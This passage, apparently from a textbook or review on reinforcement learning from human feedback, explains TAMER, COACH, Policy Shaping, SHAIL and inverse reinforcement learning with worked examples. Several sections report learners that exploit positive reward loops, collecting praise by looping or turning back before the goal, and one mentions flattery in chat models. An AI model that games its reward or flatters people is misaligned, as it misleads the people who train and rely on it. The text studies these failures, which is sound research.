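MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an action's advantage over the learner's average behaviour. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage is about +5 for a learner that nearly always takes the bad route and about −5 for one that nearly always takes the best route.

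The feedback matches the advantage only roughly. A dog that already takes the detour should get feedback near zero for taking it again, but people punished that dog, on average slightly more than they punished the good dog that had got worse. The labels "bad", "alright" and "good" may also have influenced the participants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

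This matters for any learner that keeps old feedback. If it averages +9.8 from early in training with −10.8 from later, it gets roughly zero for a step that the teacher first welcomed and then wanted to replace. COACH, an algorithm in the next section, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also recommends treating such feedback this way, but it relies on the 2017 experiment and adds no new test.

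### More praise than blame

Teachers often praise more than they punish, even when the learner does badly. Knox and Stone report that 16 of 18 trainers in an earlier experiment gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when performance is usually worst. In their own earlier data, 45 of 46 trainers did so over the whole session. Eight of these trainers were teaching Tetris programs that could not clear ten lines in a game.

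Too much praise does no harm to a learner that considers only immediate feedback. If the teacher adds 0.3 to every rating, the best action in each state still has the highest score. But a learner that treats feedback as reward and looks far ahead gets an extra 0.3 for every step the task continues. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth an extra 30, which may be more than the reward for finishing.

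Knox and Stone took 19 models of trainers' feedback from a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used each model as the reward function for a new learner. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 learners did as badly as the task allowed, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The learners collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task.

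Knox and Stone had 42 people train learners with different discount factors in a small maze. Of the 42 models of the trainers' feedback, 35 contained at least one positive loop. Only two thirds of these trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the ratio of reward to punishment was lower when the learner looked further ahead. One trainer reported that the robot responded only to punishment. So some people adapt to a payoff learner, unlike the teachers in the 2019 dog experiments.

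The surplus of rewards over punishments also depends on what the teacher sees. In the first dog experiment, where every possible move came up once, rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly. Designers can also reduce the harm by changing the task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that learners with high discount factors could succeed if the task continued after the goal, so that reaching it no longer cut off future praise.

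*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) retested the surplus of praise in a pilot study with 14 people. Participants watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a goal area. Half of the attempts in each set were clear failures, but people still gave on average 1.71 times as much positive as negative feedback to a robot with a plain face, and 2.65 times as much to one with large, childlike eyes. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), so the study is better evidence for a general surplus of praise than for an effect of cuteness. Some participants seemed to be encouraging the robot more than judging it, and one wrote that it "is trying his best".

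People also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted recordings of a learner's behaviour into rating classes. Some put only one recording in certain classes, so the same rating could mean different things from different people. People may also reward what pleases them, which contributes to flattery in chat models, as a later section explains.

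### Fading praise and silence

Several studies have found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. We would expect this if feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour. Once the learner nearly always takes the good action, that action is barely better than its average behaviour, so the advantage falls towards zero. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers may just get tired.

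The 2019 dog experiments give some evidence on this, because teachers had to respond after every move. On a scale from −1 to +1, praise for correct steps on the path fell by about 0.05 a day and was still around 0.4 after seven perfect days. Praise should not have fallen if the teachers were marking moves as right or wrong, and it should have come close to zero if they were reporting the advantage, so their feedback seems to mix the two.

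This decline can mislead a payoff learner. If praise for putting plates in the rack falls from 1 to 0.2, while the last praise for putting cups away was 0.5, the robot may switch to cups just when it has learned to rack the plates well.

Silence is harder still to interpret, because its meaning depends on the teacher's habits. Knox and Stone describe a trainer who rewards a robot for every move towards her and withholds reward for other moves, so her silence means that the move was wrong. If an owner speaks up only when something breaks, silence means that all is well. If an owner used to praise the robot for opening the door but no longer bothers, silence means that it should carry on as before. A learner that records silence as zero in all three cases loses this information. The evidence about silence is also less direct than the evidence about praise, because many experiments require teachers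 to respond after every action.

### Rewards meant for the next action

People may give feedback to guide a learner's next action rather than to judge its last one. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people training a simulated robot used rewards in both ways. An owner might say "good" as the robot turns towards the cutlery drawer, meaning "yes, open that one". A learner that applies the praise to its last action will learn to turn towards the drawer, but may never learn to open it.

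Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* also found that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. It is therefore useful for a learner to show what it has understood, since a teacher who misunderstands the learner will adapt their teaching in the wrong way.

Thomaz and Breazeal addressed this by giving people a separate way to guide the robot, and in a second study the robot learned significantly better on several measures. A separate button for encouragement has a similar benefit, because teachers then use the reward button less often just to encourage the learner.

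## Training a learner from rewards and punishments

People mostly use rewards and punishments to comment on the learner's actions, so algorithms designed for human teachers usually interpret the feedback rather than try to collect as much praise as possible. TAMER treats a comment as a score for an action, COACH treats it as a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour, and Policy Shaping and SABL treat it as evidence about which action is right.

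### TAMER, step by step

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Its main component is a *feedback model*, a function trained to predict the feedback that the teacher would give for any action in any state. The learner repeats this loop:

1. Observe the state.
2. Use the feedback model to predict the teacher's feedback for each available action.
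3. Take the action with the highest prediction.
4. If feedback arrives, compare it with the prediction and adjust the model to reduce the error.
5. If no feedback arrives, leave the model as it is.

Step 5 is cautious because a silent teacher may be looking away, or may have stopped because the robot is now good enough.

The robot does not explore at random. If it keeps opening the wrong drawer, the teacher keeps punishing it until its prediction for that drawer falls below its prediction for another, which it then opens. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, but it fails if the teacher doesn't know about the best action.

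### Spreading delayed feedback over recent actions

People need time to react, and a fast robot may take several more actions before the feedback arrives. TAMER therefore uses a probability distribution over the teacher's delay to give each recent action a *credit*, the probability that the feedback was meant for it. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds.

Suppose the owner's reward comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it is for, with every delay in that range equally likely, and each of the robot's actions takes 0.3 seconds. The robot turns a plate upright, then lowers it, and the owner gives a reward of 1 just as the lowering ends. The lowering began 0.3 seconds earlier, so the reward is for the lowering only if the delay was between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, which is a quarter of the range. The lowering therefore gets a quarter of the credit, and the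 turning gets the other three quarters.

If the model predicted 0.4 for turning and 0 for lowering, its combined prediction was 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3, and the error is 0.7. Each prediction then changes by the step size times the error times the credit. With a step size of 0.2:

| Action | Credit | Old prediction | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the plate upright | 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.105 | 0.505 |
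| Lower the plate | 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.035 | 0.035 |

Some of the credit goes to the wrong action, but this matters less as feedback accumulates, because different actions precede the right one each time.

The learner in this example stores one number for each action. Knox and Stone's model instead computes its predictions from features of the state and action, so each update also changes the predictions for similar situations.

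### Why TAMER ignores future feedback

TAMER ignores future feedback, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher considers an action's consequences before judging it. If the owner praises the robot for opening the dishwasher, that praise already reflects the plates that can now go in. Ignoring future feedback also protects the learner from the loops of praise that trapped the payoff learners in the dog experiments.

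The disadvantage is more work for the teacher. Knox, Stone and Breazeal write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013) that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior". An owner can't reward only a full rack, but must also judge the intermediate steps, at least until the model can generalise from them. Knox and colleagues did use TAMER to teach a physical robot, Nexi, to follow its trainer or keep away.

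### Fast learning and a low ceiling in Tetris

In the 2009 experiments, nine people who knew nothing about the algorithm trained TAMER to play Tetris, using two keys for reward and punishment. After the trainers had done two practice runs, Knox and Stone recorded a third and compared it with published results for methods that learn from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
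|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

A person can see at once that leaving a hole in the stack is bad, while an automatic method may need hundreds of games to discover it. But the best automatic method eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the player trained by people. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the player further. The simple linear model may also have limited the player's performance, so the low scores do not necessarily show the limit of what people can judge.

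The better method therefore depends on how practical it is to make many attempts. A computer can simulate three thousand games of Tetris quickly, but a household robot that loaded the dishwasher once a day would need more than eight years to make as many attempts.

Nineteen people trained TAMER to drive a car out of a valley, with less dramatic results. On average, it beat an ordinary reinforcement learner for the first five attempts, but then a well-tuned version of that learner caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

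### COACH changes the policy directly

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper on changing feedback, has no feedback model. It uses each signal to change the policy itself:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size, f is the feedback, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s. Praise raises the action's probability and punishment lowers it. If the robot chooses between two racks with equal probability and the owner rewards its choice, an update might raise that rack's probability from 50 to 60 per cent. If the probability were already 95 per cent, the same reward would add only about 0.2 percentage points.

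This is a standard reinforcement learning update with the teacher's feedback in place of a computed advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback for each action equals its advantage on average. The feedback may also include an amount that depends only on the state, so in the basic update, a teacher who is equally generous about every action in a state does no harm on average. Real teachers may not meet these conditions, because they have to estimate the learner's policy from its behaviour.

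COACH handles delays by applying each signal to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of past update directions in which older ones count for less, so one reward can strengthen a sequence of actions.

### Limits of the convergence result

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that COACH leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so γ must be above 0.6. If the teacher's feedback consists of these rewards, COACH goes left whatever the value of γ.

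The E-COACH variant multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It has convergence proofs for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, and a score of 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one.

The proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes that the task never ends. E-COACH in effect maximises the discounted total of the feedback, so if the task ends at the goal, a learner that gives enough weight to future feedback can earn more by turning back just before the goal and collecting the marks for the approach again. The proof therefore does not rule out the loops of praise seen with the virtual dog.

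Shah and colleagues also ran the algorithms in a simulated grid of 100 squares. As expected, TAMER did well with right-or-wrong marks and badly with immediate rewards, since it assumes that the teacher's feedback already accounts for an action's later consequences. It also had difficulty with advantages, though Shah and colleagues note that it had done well with them in other experiments.

### The robot that moved when praised for staying

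MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons.

In one of these two, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a reward of 4. COACH used a very long trace for rewards of this size. The trace decayed by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so an action's share of the credit took almost four minutes to halve, and the reward strengthened actions from the whole journey. TAMER spread credit over less than a second. The trainer had co-written the paper and knew how to use these features, so we can't tell from this trial how an ordinary owner would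 manage.

Another test showed how TAMER can unlearn a correct response. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for doing so, it moved forward.

Suppose the model predicted 4 for staying and 2 for moving. TAMER treats the new reward of 1 as a measurement of what staying is worth, so it lowers the prediction from 4 towards 1. Once the prediction falls below 2, the robot chooses to move. Since praise often fades as the learner improves, a TAMER robot could lose a skill this way even though the teacher still approves of it. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

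### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Policy Shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses the Advise calculation from the previous section to turn "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability that each action is right. It combines this with a probability for each action based on what the learner has found out from a task reward. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) describes the rule for combining them, which is to multiply the two probabilities for each action and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

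For example, the robot's own experience might give the upper rack a probability of 30 per cent and the lower rack 70 per cent, while the owner's labels give 80 and 20. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the robot picks the upper rack with a probability of 63 per cent. Many consistent labels from the owner would outweigh the robot's own experience, which it relies on when there are no labels.

The method's results depend heavily on how reliable the teacher is assumed to be. The earlier example assumed that 80 per cent of labels were correct, which gave odds of 64 to 1. If only 60 per cent are correct, the odds should be about 3.4 to 1. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the original experiments used a simulated teacher, and calls for tests with people.

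SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), by Loftin and colleagues, also weighs feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher wants. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it also has adjustable parameters for how often the teacher gives explicit praise or punishment, and can learn them during training. This lets it learn from silence. The table shows what silence would mean from two owners who never give the wrong label:

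| Owner's habit | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Odds that a silent owner approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises 20% of right actions, punishes 80% of wrong ones | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Praises 80% of right actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones | 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 |

An owner may also be silent because they have left the kitchen. A learner that relies only on the owner's usual habits would mistakenly count every quiet minute as more evidence. *FRESH* (2020) reduces the ambiguity by giving the teacher two extra options, "not sure" and "skip". The teacher can choose "skip" when they think an attempt has already had enough feedback.

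Policy Shaping and SABL both assume that the teacher judges an action the same way throughout training, so they mistake rising standards for uncertainty.

### Adding demonstrations

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest starting COACH from a policy learned from demonstrations. Corrections can also serve as feedback. Welte and Rayyes describe methods that ignore the content of a correction and train the robot to make human intervention less likely.

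*Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) combines demonstrations with a *shaping reward*, a rough rule about good behaviour, such as a penalty for collisions. Its algorithm, SHAIL, looks for the policy with the highest shaping reward among those that fit the demonstrations almost as well as possible. On average, the chosen policy can make each recorded action at most about 1 per cent less probable than the best-fitting policy does, so if the rule and the teacher disagree in a demonstrated state, the policy usually follows the teacher.

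The rule helps by excluding policies that fit the demonstrations but behave badly elsewhere. In the simplest setting, where the learner can match every demonstration exactly, the probability that it departs from the teacher somewhere in an attempt is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at most

ln(M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of policies that the shaping reward ranks at least as high as the teacher's. With 100 demonstrations and δ = 5 per cent, a million candidate policies give a limit of 17 per cent. If the rule ranks all but a thousand of them below the teacher's policy, the limit falls to 10 per cent. A bad rule leaves M at a million, so it cannot make the guarantee worse than that of imitation alone.

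In a simulated driving task, SHAIL predicted the expert's actions in new states better than plain imitation did, especially with few demonstrations. It kept some of this advantage when the shaping reward penalised all tailgating, even though the expert tended to tailgate small cars. The experts were programs, and the shaping reward was a written function. A model of a person's feedback could replace that function, but it would contain errors that the written rules did not, and Judah and colleagues did not test one. SHAIL also needs a simulator to try out policies.

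### Adding a task reward

Sometimes software can measure success, for instance by counting the plates in the rack, but the reward comes too rarely to learn from quickly. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) distinguishes three ways to add the teacher's feedback: to the reward, to the learner's estimate of each action's value, or to its choice of action. Policy Shaping and *control sharing* both add it to the choice of action. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes control sharing as a random choice at each step between the learner's policy and the one derived from the teacher.

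Adding feedback to the reward is risky because it can change which policy is best. One kind of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called a potential, and each move earns

γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

With γ = 1, a robot that goes round in a circle gains exactly as much as it loses, so it has no incentive to loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that this form of reward leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the potential stays fixed. The loops in the dog experiments showed that people's feedback doesn't have this form.

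A 2015 proposal claimed to convert any advice into a safe bonus by learning the potential during training. According to the review, later researchers proved the claim wrong, and correcting the method removed much of its benefit. Their alternative applies the advice only when the learner chooses an action, and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under their conditions, the learner then reaches the best policy for the task reward even if the advice was misleading. Fading out the advice is sensible if the task reward is trustworthy, but if the reward only counts plates, it may also remove what the owner taught about handling them gently.

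### Predictions in states that nobody has judged

A feedback model gives a number for every state and action, including those the teacher never saw. For a new state, the number depends on which features it shares with states the teacher has judged. If the owner praised the robot for gripping steel pans firmly, the model may predict praise for gripping a wine glass firmly, because both are objects in the gripper.

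The TurtleBot was in such a state when it could see both objects. Suppose the ball adds 4 to the prediction for staying and the cylinder adds 2 to the prediction for moving. The robot stays, as the trainer wanted, but only because the trainer pressed the button more often in the ball lesson. If the trainer had given more rewards in the cylinder lesson, the robot would have moved, even though the trainer never indicated which object should take priority.

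TAMER's predictions don't indicate how much evidence supports them, and it takes the action with the highest prediction even when that prediction is a guess. COACH has no feedback model but has the same weakness, because its policy also gives probabilities for actions in unfamiliar states. While the teacher is watching, one scolding can begin to correct a bad guess. After the teacher leaves, or when the robot moves to another kitchen, the guess remains until someone gives feedback on the resulting action.

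### Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

The early versions relied on features that the designers chose by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network that learned from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Learning to interpret the images from a person's button presses would take far too many presses, so the researchers first trained part of the network, without a teacher, to compress screen images into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. Only the small remaining network learned from the person's feedback. The software also stored every feedback signal and reused it many times.

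Nine people each trained one agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Every agent at least matched its trainer's own score, and six beat it. Their average score also beat a professional game tester's. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. People can evidently judge throws they could not make themselves, although this was tested in only one game with four actions.

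Trainers usually waited 2 to 4 seconds, until the pins had fallen, before responding. Assuming a uniform delay distribution reaching back 4 seconds produced better players than using a distribution from the 2009 paper. The uniform distribution gives about half the credit to actions more than 2 seconds old, while the 2009 one gives them under 1 per cent.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) built Deep COACH in a similar way and tested it in Minecraft. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 signals. The researchers kept the probabilities of the different actions close together, so that a few signals could change what the learner did. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but needed more feedback before its behaviour changed. On the patrol, it sometimes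 forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Two of the researchers acted as trainers, and they slowed the game to give themselves time to react.

Deep COACH also reuses old feedback, although COACH assumes that feedback depends on the learner's current behavior. Praise that meant "better than what you usually do" may no longer be true a hundred updates later. The algorithm adjusts for the change in how likely the learner is to take the action, but not for any change in how the teacher would judge it.

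### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses changing standards by turning live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time. If the owner gives one movement 0.4 and another 0.7 a few seconds later, the software records only that the second was better. It never directly compares a 0.7 from last week, when the owner was easier to please, with today's 0.4. The method also combines models trained on different people's feedback to reduce the effect of individual habits.

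Like its predecessor, GUIDE, it trains a reward model that continues to score the learner after the person has left. Training can then run much longer than a person would be willing to give feedback, but nobody checks the scores in the new states the policy reaches as it keeps changing. Reward models trained on comparisons are also the basis of preference training for language models, which a later section covers.

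*Pref-GUIDE* also cites evidence that using a teacher's live scores directly as rewards can work very well on difficult visual tasks.

An agent can also save the teacher's time by asking for help less often. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm asks for help only when its progress stalls or reverses. It learned to pick up a cube in every test with about half as many requests as a robot that always asked. However, a robot that asked at random did equally well with slightly fewer requests, so the experiment gives no evidence that the timing helped. The teacher was a program that supplied the right action, and the robot observed only the cube's position.

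The theory has advanced less than the engineering. The August 2026 comparison in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists a formal guarantee for COACH but none for TAMER, Deep TAMER or Policy Shaping.

### Choosing a method

Asking the teacher for a better action is usually worthwhile if the teacher can name one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a user study comparing a learner that took advice about actions with one that took only praise and criticism. The learner that took advice needed less training time and performed better, and people preferred using it. If the teacher can only judge actions, the choice of training method depends mainly on how the teacher gives feedback and what other information is available.

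| Situation | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher watches closely and uses signals of steady strength | TAMER, or Deep TAMER for images | Skills that disappear when praise gets weaker |
| The teacher expects more as the learner improves | COACH, with little reuse of old feedback | Feedback that doesn't match the advantage |
| The teacher gives only "right" and "wrong" and keeps the same standard | Policy Shaping if there is also a task reward; SABL if silence is informative | A wrong estimate of the teacher's reliability; silence from an absent teacher |
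| Software can measure success reliably | A task reward, with feedback that guides the choice of action and fades out | Anything the teacher cares about that the reward leaves out |
| There are some demonstrations, a simulator and a few general rules | SHAIL | Rules that conflict with the teacher in states without demonstrations |
| The teacher can stay only briefly | A reward model trained on short-range comparisons | Scores in states the teacher never saw |

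These recommendations are tentative because much of the evidence comes from simulated teachers or from researchers training their own algorithms. A short trial with the intended teachers is worthwhile, especially to measure how long they take to respond. Developers should also save each signal with its time, the learner's recent actions and the version of the policy. They can then change the assumed delay, or reinterpret scores as comparisons, without asking the teacher to start again.

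## Inferring the teacher's goal from demonstrations

With a different dishwasher, a robot that copies its owner's movements may put plates where the rack has no slots, but the owner still wants clean, unbroken dishes. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this goal from the demonstrations and represent it as a reward, which the learner can use to train a policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, argues that such policies are generally more robust than policies that copy the demonstrations when the situation differs from training, because the learner can depart from the demonstrations and still serve the teacher's intent.

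A learner that infers its teacher's goal can often match the teacher after very few demonstrations. But demonstrations in one environment usually fit many different goals, and these can require different behaviour in other environments.

### Matching the teacher's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a list of *features*, numbers from 0 to 1 that describe a state, such as whether a car is in the right lane. The designer chooses the features. The algorithm assumes that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights:

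R(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + … + wₖ·φₖ(s)

A policy's *discounted feature count* μ is the average, over its attempts, of how much of a feature it collects, with later steps counting for less:

μ = φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …

The total reward a policy can expect is then w₁·μ₁ + … + wₖ·μₖ. Two policies with the same counts therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner can do as well as the teacher without ever finding out the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

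1. Estimate the teacher's feature counts from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy for the learner and compute its counts.
3. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every learner policy so far by the largest margin.
4. Stop if this margin is below a small tolerance ε.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the reward with these weights.
6. Compute the new policy's counts and return to step 3.

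The result is a list of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average counts close to the teacher's.

### An example with two features

Suppose the features are "carrying a plate towards the rack" and "gripper close to a glass". With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each feature's discounted count can be at most 10.

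| Policy | Weights used to train it | Carrying | Close to a glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 6 | 2 |
| First learner policy | None (random actions) | 2 | 2 |
| Second learner policy | +1 for carrying, 0 for glasses | 8 | 8 |
| Third learner policy | +1 for carrying, −1 for glasses | 7 | 1 |

The teacher differs from the first policy only in carrying more plates, so the first reward gives weight to carrying and none to glasses. To maximise this reward, the second policy carries plates along the shortest route, right past the glasses. A reward for carrying alone can't score the teacher above the second policy, so the next weights also penalise being close to a glass.

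The algorithm stops after the third policy because a mixture of the three matches the teacher exactly. If the robot uses the first policy in two attempts out of nine, the second in one and the third in six, its average counts are 6 and 2.

The guarantee follows from the formula for total reward. If the learner's counts are within a distance ε of the teacher's, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most ε. If the true reward also depends on something the features miss, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest resulting error in any state's reward.

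The teacher's counts are only an estimate, so the guarantee also needs enough demonstrations. With k features and a probability of at least 1 − δ, this number is sufficient:

2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

For the two kitchen features, with δ = 5 per cent and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total), the number is about 1,750. It depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

### One demonstration of each driving style

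In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 16,384 squares, divided into 64 regions, each with its own reward. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in each square, and acted at random in squares it had not seen, needed far more. The algorithm had to estimate only 64 numbers, but it also had an exact model of how actions moved the agent, which a real robot would have to learn.

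The next experiment used a driving simulator in which the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection.

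| Style | Teacher's collisions (discounted share of time) | Learner's collisions | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
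| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced every style. In the last two, the teacher collided equally often, but the inferred weight on collisions was high for the driver who aimed at other cars and close to zero for the one who ignored them. Abbeel and Ng point out that the theory does not guarantee such sensible weights, because the algorithm only needs to match the feature counts and may never recover the teacher's true reward. They tested the learner in the same simulator, so the experiment shows that it could cope with new traffic, but not whether it could cope with a changed environment.

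### The star the learner cannot collect

At each step, the algorithm chooses a reward that separates the teacher from the learner's policies so far. In the kitchen example, the third policy carries more than the teacher and spends less time near glasses, so an owner who cares about both would prefer it. But the matching mixture acts at random in two attempts out of nine to match the teacher's averages. A designer who inspects the policies can pick the third, but the matching procedure does not favour it.

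A reward that separates teacher from learner can also favour something the learner cannot do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The best way to tell them apart is then the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on this rule tries to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the person by other means. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the learner can optimise any of the rewards as well as the teacher can.

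Christiano suggests that the person find out which rule differs for the learner, stop collecting stars, and demonstrate again. Likewise, if a robot has only one gripper, an owner who normally steadies each plate with a second hand could load the dishwasher with one hand. This is harder when the person and the learner would naturally play in very different ways. Christiano suggests that the person could then direct the learner's character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the demonstrations contain only movements the learner can make. This is part of a wider case for imitation, which a later section examines.

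### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell then choose from this set using further criteria, since a useful reward should clearly distinguish good policies from bad ones. These criteria exclude the zero reward, but they cannot show which remaining reward the teacher has in mind.

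Suppose a robot stands in a kitchen doorway and can go left to the dishwasher or right to the fridge, where it then stays. The owner always goes left. Here are two rewards that explain this, with γ = 0.9:

| Reward | Left, old kitchen | Right, old kitchen | Left, new kitchen | Right, new kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step at the dishwasher | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 for turning left in the doorway | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

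In the new kitchen, the dishwasher is on the right. The first reward leads the robot there, while the second leads it to the fridge. An owner with either goal would give the same demonstrations in the old kitchen, so the robot could not learn which goal is right from any number of them. Inferring a reward therefore has the same problem as copying the owner's actions.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) traces the problem to the safe bonus described in the previous section, γ·Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), which never changes which policy is best. If Φ is 10 at the dishwasher and 0 elsewhere, adding this bonus to the first reward produces the second. The robot gets 0.9·10 = 9 for turning left, and at the dishwasher the bonus of 9 − 10 cancels the reward of 1. But if the robot stores the 9 as a reward for turning left, rather than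 for arriving at the dishwasher, it will still get 9 for turning left after the dishwasher has moved.

### Demonstrations in several tasks

A second kitchen would help separate the two goals, since an owner who wanted the dishwasher would turn right in that one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how much such variety helps. In its model, a person has a fixed reward unknown to the learner, and each task adds a known reward. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parallel parking, while the person's own reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

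If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For example, a household robot might put its owner in a situation where avoiding a scratched pan takes 30 extra seconds. If the owner takes the extra time, avoiding the scratch takes 45 extra seconds in the next situation; otherwise, it takes 15. Amin, Jiang and Singh construct tasks that do this for every state at once. If each state's hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every state's reward, which never affects behaviour. However, the learner must be free to design the tasks, including what each action leads to, and few owners would give a robot that much control over their home.

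When the learner cannot choose, the aim is to limit how often it surprises the person by acting noticeably worse than they would. The learner keeps a set of hidden rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at the centre. After each surprise, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out roughly half of the set. With d unknown weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε, the number of surprises is at most

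2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε)

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 surprises with two weights and about 2,400 with 15. It holds for any number of tasks in any order. Amin, Jiang and Singh also prove that in the worst case every method must make at least a constant times d·log(1/ε) mistakes.

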